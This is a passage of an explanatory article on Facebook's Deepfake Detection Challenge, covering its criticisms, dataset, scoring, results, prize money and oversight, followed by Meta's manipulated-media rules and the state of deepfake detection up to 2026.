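At the briefing, Schroepfer said that Facebook had not yet seen deepfakes as a "huge problem" on its platforms. He worried that they were becoming cheaper, faster and easier to make, and that misuse would grow as more people could make them. He told Kahn that researchers in some cases now needed only a single still image. The week before, Zao, a Chinese app that puts the user's face into film scenes, had reached the top of the country's app store. It worked only with scenes its makers had prepared, and the results were still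 crude, but it required no skill. Schroepfer did not want to discover "a massive problem" after failing to invest in research.

### Objections

Henry Ajder, an analyst who tracked deepfakes in circulation, thought the publicity could itself do harm. He told MIT Technology Review that talk of deepfakes gave politicians a way to dismiss genuine recordings, and that "the mere idea of deepfakes is already creating a lot of problems". He doubted that anyone would use the technology as a serious political weapon for some time. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) explains that his employer, Deeptrace, sold detection and monitoring. The company therefore stood to gain from alarm about deepfakes, which makes his doubts more persuasive.

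Schroepfer had already conceded half of this when he said that the problem had not yet arrived. He would presumably reply to the rest that detectors take time to build, so a company that waits for the first damaging video will not have a detector ready. This justifies the research but does not answer Ajder's point about publicity, which a contest needs to attract entrants.

Ajder expected stalking and bullying to come first. The British paper cites Deeptrace's count of about 8,000 deepfake pornographic videos on adult websites, many of them probably crude. A detector has little to offer here, because most viewers would already know that the videos were fake, and this did not make them less distressing for the women in them. Facebook already prohibited pornography, real or fake, so detection could help more on a site that allows pornography but wants to remove the forgeries. Vice noted that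 all seven of the experts in Facebook's announcement were men, although the people whom deepfakes had actually harmed were women.

Another objection was that the contest left out cheapfakes such as the slowed Pelosi clip, since Schroepfer's stated goal covered only video altered with AI. Paris and Donovan (2019) argue in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, published on 18 September by the research institute Data & Society, that successful visual deception has never required advanced technology. People can use a lookalike, change the speed of a recording, or present footage of one event as footage of another. Paris said in remarks carried by Fox News that the panic over deepfakes "justifies quick technical solutions" that leave structural inequality untouched.

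Facebook had a reasonable technical reason for the narrower scope, although Schroepfer did not give one. Face-swap detectors look for traces left by the process of making the new face. A slowed video has no such traces, and a genuine video with a false caption has no altered pixels at all. Including such material would have meant working on several unrelated problems instead of one hard one. But the narrower scope excluded the Pelosi video, a cheapfake and the most damaging political fake of the year so far.

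WITNESS raised the most practical concerns, in a post of 19 September about joining the Steering Committee. It wanted the committee to judge detectors by more than accuracy. People outside the United States and Europe had to be able to get and use them, a need that a recent meeting in Brazil had reinforced. The tools also had to explain their results, because a journalist cannot persuade a sceptical audience with an unexplained number. And they had to work on the videos that fact-checkers receive, which are often compressed, altered only in part, and shared across several social networks.

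Schroepfer's promise of open-source tools that everyone could use partly addressed the first of these. But free code is of limited use to a small newsroom with nobody to run it, and he had not mentioned explanations or compressed video. A leaderboard that ranks detectors by accuracy gives entrants no reason to make their results explainable, and it rewards them for handling compressed video only if the test set contains some. Facebook and its partners had not yet published the scoring rules, and WITNESS would be on the committee that helped settle them.

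## What became of the promises, October 2019 to December 2026

Google released a collection of deepfakes on 24 September 2019, nineteen days after Schroepfer wrote that the industry lacked a great dataset. Dufour and Gully (2019) wrote in *Contributing Data to Deepfake Detection Research* that Google had spent the past year filming paid, consenting actors and had made thousands of deepfakes from the footage. Researchers could download the collection free, but it had only 28 actors.

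Facebook kept to its timetable. On 21 October it gave researchers a preview of about 5,200 clips, and the same day Amazon's cloud computing business joined the contest, offering up to $1 million in computing credits and taking a seat on the Steering Committee, according to a post by Facebook's AI division (Meta AI, 2019).

Dolhansky, Howes and colleagues (2019), in *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset*, made the preview's face swaps from footage of 66 actors, using two methods that they did not identify. They also proposed a score that allows for how rare deepfakes are on a real platform:

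wP = TP / (TP + α·FP)

Here TP is the number of fakes a detector correctly flags, FP is the number of real videos it wrongly flags, and α is how many times more real videos per fake the platform has than the test. The team thought a realistic α might be 40 million but used 100, because the preview had so few real videos that a single false alarm would have changed the score sharply. They then tuned three existing detectors to score well. The best was right about 93% of the videos it flagged but caught only 8% of the deepfakes.

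The contest opened on 11 December at NeurIPS, as promised, and closed on 31 March 2020. Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, ran it. Under the terms in Facebook AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge launches with new dataset and Kaggle site* (2019), access to the videos remained restricted and prizewinners had to publish their code. Facebook kept its promise to make the data freely available, but only after the contest ended. In June 2020 it released the data to users outside the contest who had an Amazon cloud account.

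### The full dataset

Facebook filmed 3,426 actors, for a total of 38 days of footage, but ran short of time and computing power and used only 960 of them. Training the face-swap networks took 18 years of processor time, spread over more than 800 graphics processors. Dolhansky and colleagues give the make-up of the finished collection, in clips of ten seconds each:

| Part | Clips | Deepfakes | People |
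|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 119,154 | 100,000 | 486 |
| Public test set | 4,000 | 2,000 | 214 |
| Black-box test set, Facebook's own videos | 5,000 | 2,500 | 260 |
| Total | 128,154 | 104,500 | 960 |

The black-box test set also had 5,000 clips from the internet, which Facebook did not release. Half of them were deepfakes. No actor appeared in more than one part of the dataset.

The team used eight manipulation methods, counting sharpening and voice swaps, but most of the fakes came from autoencoders, as most public deepfakes did. They degraded about 79% of the public test clips and of their own clips in the black-box set, for instance by blurring them, lowering the resolution or overlaying text. This partly met WITNESS's request for detectors that work on the degraded copies fact-checkers receive.

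### The results

The best detector scored 82.56% on the public test set. The winner, Selim Seferbekov, a machine learning engineer in Belarus, scored 65.18% on the black-box set, according to Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020). He had ranked fourth on the public leaderboard, and the second-place team had ranked 37th.

Facebook was inconsistent about what these percentages measure. Its results post calls them accuracy, the share of videos a detector classifies correctly, while Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Dataset* (2020) calls them average precision, which summarises how often a detector's flags are correct as it flags more videos. Accuracy seems more likely, because Dolhansky and colleagues report an average precision of 75.3% for the best detectors on the internet videos alone. Those videos were the harder half of the test, so an average precision of 65% on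 the whole test would be surprisingly low.

The contest ranked entries by a different measure, log loss. A detector gives each video a probability p of being fake. Its penalty is −ln(p) if the video is fake and −ln(1 − p) if it is real, and its score is the average penalty, so lower is better. Seferbekov's detector scored 0.20 on Facebook's own videos but 0.66 on videos from the internet, barely better than the ln 2, or about 0.69, it would have scored by answering 50% every time.

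That comparison makes the detectors look a little worse than they were, because log loss penalizes confident mistakes severely. Given one real and one fake video from the internet, the best detectors rated the fake as more suspicious about 73% of the time. As Dolhansky and colleagues argue, some of what the detectors had learned carried over to real deepfakes, but not well enough for a platform to rely on them.

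To see why, suppose a detector is right 65% of the time on both real and fake videos, and a platform runs it on a million videos, 100 of which are fake. It catches 65 of the fakes. It also wrongly flags 35% of the 999,900 real videos, which is 349,965, so only about one flag in 5,400 is correct.

A sensible platform would set the detector to flag fewer videos. On the internet videos, Seferbekov's detector could catch 10% of the fakes with 98% of its flags correct, or about 250 fakes and five false alarms among 2,500 real videos. At the same rates, it would catch 10 of the 100 fakes in the million videos and wrongly flag about 2,000 real ones, though five false alarms are too few for a precise estimate. Reviewers could work through 2,000 videos, but they would not see the 90 fakes the detector missed.

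The team had designed its weighted score for this problem, but did not use it to rank the entries because the values can be tiny and noisy. That was reasonable for picking a winner, but it meant that entrants competed on a test where half the videos were fake, with no special reason to avoid the false alarms that would matter most to Facebook.

Schroepfer could still point to progress. He told VentureBeat that the first serious entries had been about 59% accurate and that nine months earlier nobody could have downloaded a good detector. Existing detectors had performed poorly in October, which supports him. The public got the open-source tools he had promised, but Facebook preferred to keep its own detector secret. Schroepfer told Kahn (2020), in *Facebook contest shows just how hard it is to detect deepfakes*, that the company would borrow ideas from Seferbekov's software rather than use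 it, partly so that people could not work out how to trick Facebook's system.

### Participants and money

Published counts of the entrants differ. Meta AI gives 2,114 participants, but Dolhansky and colleagues give 2,114 teams. Albumentations' *Deepfake Detection Challenge*, a web page about the winning entries, lists 2,904 competitors in 2,114 teams, which would explain the difference. Packt's *Introducing the competition*, a data science book chapter, also lists 2,904 people, but in 2,265 teams. The best estimate is therefore about 2,900 people in at least 2,100 teams.

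Sources disagree much more about the number of submissions. Meta AI reports 35,109 models and Packt reports 8,951 submissions, but they may have been counting different things. Kahn's "more than 3,500" is probably a mistake for 35,000.

The prizes totaled $1 million, half of it for first place. Facebook had pledged more than $10 million, and Schroepfer said in June 2020 that it had contributed roughly that much. In its December post, Facebook described the whole sum as "awards and grants", although in September the money had also been meant to pay for making the videos. Facebook's posts on the launch, the dataset and the results do not break down the sum. In its October post, Facebook referred readers to the contest's website for information on grants.

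Computing for the face swaps probably accounts for little of the gap. It took eighteen processor-years, or about 158,000 hours, which would have cost under $500,000 at $3 an hour, a plausible rental price at the time. Most of the remaining $8.5 million presumably went to actors, staff and research grants, but without a breakdown nobody outside Facebook can tell how much researchers received.

### The oversight

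The Partnership on AI's claims about its own role became more modest. In September 2019 Lyons had promised independent oversight of the challenge, including its scoring. On the day of the launch, the Partnership's *On AI & Media Integrity* described the Steering Committee as "guiding challenge governance" and helping to shape the scoring, the leaderboard and access to the entrants' models. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021), co-written by a member of the Partnership's staff, described an advisory role, in which nine experts had "weighed in" on the governance of a competition "funded by Facebook".

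In the contest's one serious dispute, two teams that had led the preliminary standings lost their places because Facebook ruled that they had trained on outside data the rules did not allow. One of them, All Faces Are Real, had taken faces from YouTube videos whose licence permitted commercial use. Synced's *Facebook and Kaggle Face Backlash After Disqualifying Apparent ‘Deepfake Detection Challenge’ Winner* (2020) quotes the team as saying that Facebook and Kaggle asked for permission from each person shown, but that it had no means of identifying them.

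Facebook had a principled reason to insist on consent, since it had paid its own actors for theirs, but it should have made the requirement clear before the deadline. Seferbekov himself had asked about using YouTube videos, and his question went unanswered for three months. All Faces Are Real ended up seventh and lost the $500,000 first prize. The team's account describes dealing with Facebook and Kaggle, and the Steering Committee plays no part in it, although a dispute over the rules between the sponsor and the apparent winner was an obvious case for an independent overseer.

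The worry that Facebook might favour its own entry did not come true. The entry had run-time problems on the black-box test and never appeared on the final leaderboard.

The Partnership published its lessons from the contest on 12 March 2020. Leibowicz (2020), in *A Report on the Deepfake Detection Challenge*, announced six insights and described the central difficulty as giving journalists and fact-checkers around the world better access to detectors while keeping the detectors from forgers. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020), the report recommended giving trusted groups the code at once and everyone else after six to twelve months. It also recommended using part of the prize money to reward tools that are easy to use and that explain their results, for example by marking the altered part of the picture. It advised organisers to attack the detectors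 before releasing them, repeat such contests often, and consult outsiders early.

Facebook followed some of this advice. Researchers from Oxford, the National University of Singapore and the Technical University of Munich tried to trick the winners' detectors before the winners published their code. But the report came out less than three weeks before the deadline, too late to change what entrants were competing on, and there was no prize for an explanation. Leibowicz and colleagues later called the problem of access the "detection dilemma". After consulting ten specialists, they concluded there was no best way to resolve it.

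### Facebook's deepfake rule

On 6 January 2020, while the contest was still running, Facebook announced the policy that Zuckerberg had promised. It would remove a video if AI had made or altered it and it would probably mislead an average person into thinking that someone had said something they had not. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook announces ban on manipulated media* (2020) reproduces the policy's text, which exempts parody and satire.

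The rule would not have removed the Pelosi video, which Fortune (2020) noted was technically not a deepfake. It also covered only false words, so it would apparently have allowed a silent deepfake of a candidate taking a bribe, the first of Schiff's scenarios.

Four years later the company agreed that the rule was too narrow. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, had made this criticism and had also argued that Meta was removing videos unnecessarily. In *Our Approach to Labeling AI-Generated Content and Manipulated Media*, Bickert (2024) announced that Meta would label AI-made material from May 2024 and stop removing videos under the 2020 rule in July. It would still remove anything that broke its other rules, such as those on voter interference.

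The labels depended on markers that AI tools put in their output files, or on the person posting to disclose the material's origin. Photographers soon found "Made with AI" labels on pictures they had only retouched. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" in July, and in September it announced that it would move the label into a menu for material that had only been edited.

### Deepfakes in the 2020 election

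Schiff had feared a decisive forgery in the 2020 election, but no one has shown that there was one. Bickert called deepfakes "still rare" in January 2020, and in June Schroepfer told Kahn that they were "not currently a big issue" on Facebook's platforms. In 2024, Bickert wrote that realistic AI-generated content had been rare when the company wrote its rule.

All this evidence comes from Facebook, which could not count the fakes it missed. Still, a forged video needs a large audience to swing an election, and that audience would have included reporters and the victim's own campaign. The forecast was wrong about 2020, though Schroepfer had presented the contest as preparation for a problem that had not yet arrived.

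### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Detectors still have the problem shown by the gap between the public and black-box scores in 2020. *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a test collection from a team that included researchers at the non-profit TrueMedia.org, contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had posted on social media or submitted to a detection service in 2024. Many detectors have high reported accuracy on academic datasets, but *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) presents evidence that those datasets are out of date and unlike the deepfakes people now meet. This criticism presumably also applies to the DFDC's videos, because Facebook made them with 2019 methods.

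WITNESS (2025) found that detectors can work very well on clear footage, such as a deepfake of a former adviser to Ukraine's president speaking straight to the camera, but often do worse in everyday use. WITNESS also leads a group of forensic experts who examine suspect media for journalists and human rights workers. Tech Policy Press (2025) concluded from that group's cases that long, highly realistic videos were outpacing detectors.

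Researchers still use contests to find better ways to detect deepfakes. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* describes one that tested detectors on material degraded in ways entrants did not know beforehand. The contest drew 337 participants and 57 final entries. The organisers allowed only 24 hours for the test run, to keep entrants from training on the test material.

The British government has backed a separate contest, also called the Deepfake Detection Challenge. Identity Week, a trade publication, names the Home Office, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the Alan Turing Institute among the contest's organisers. About 150 people attended an event to propose problems for entrants to solve. The contest drew 17 submissions, and the organisers assembled about two million pieces of media for it, many times more than Facebook had made.

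Meta still could not automatically label AI-generated videos in March 2026, when the Oversight Board ruled on a clip about the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran. The clip was presented as showing ruined buildings in the Israeli city of Haifa and had more than 700,000 views. According to the Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), Meta could automatically label only still images, using the markers in their files. For video, it relied on users to disclose their use of AI or on its policy staff to step in.

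Six users reported the clip, but no human reviewer at Meta looked at it until the Board took up the case. An automated Meta system flagged it as possible misinformation the day it appeared and queued it for outside fact-checkers. They had more material than they could handle and never reached it, and a better detector alone would not have shortened their queue.

The DFDC would have been little help with the Haifa clip, which was an AI-made scene of smoke and rubble rather than a deepfake of a person. The challenge trained detectors on swapped faces, and Seferbekov's detector began by finding a face in the picture.

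The Board found that Meta should have given the clip its most prominent AI label, and urged the company to invest in stronger detection tools for video, audio and images. It also saw the liar's dividend in the crises in Iran and Venezuela in early 2026, when people passed off AI-made material as real and dismissed real footage as fake. Meta replied on 8 May. It declined to write separate rules for AI-generated content, according to the Oversight Board's *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*.
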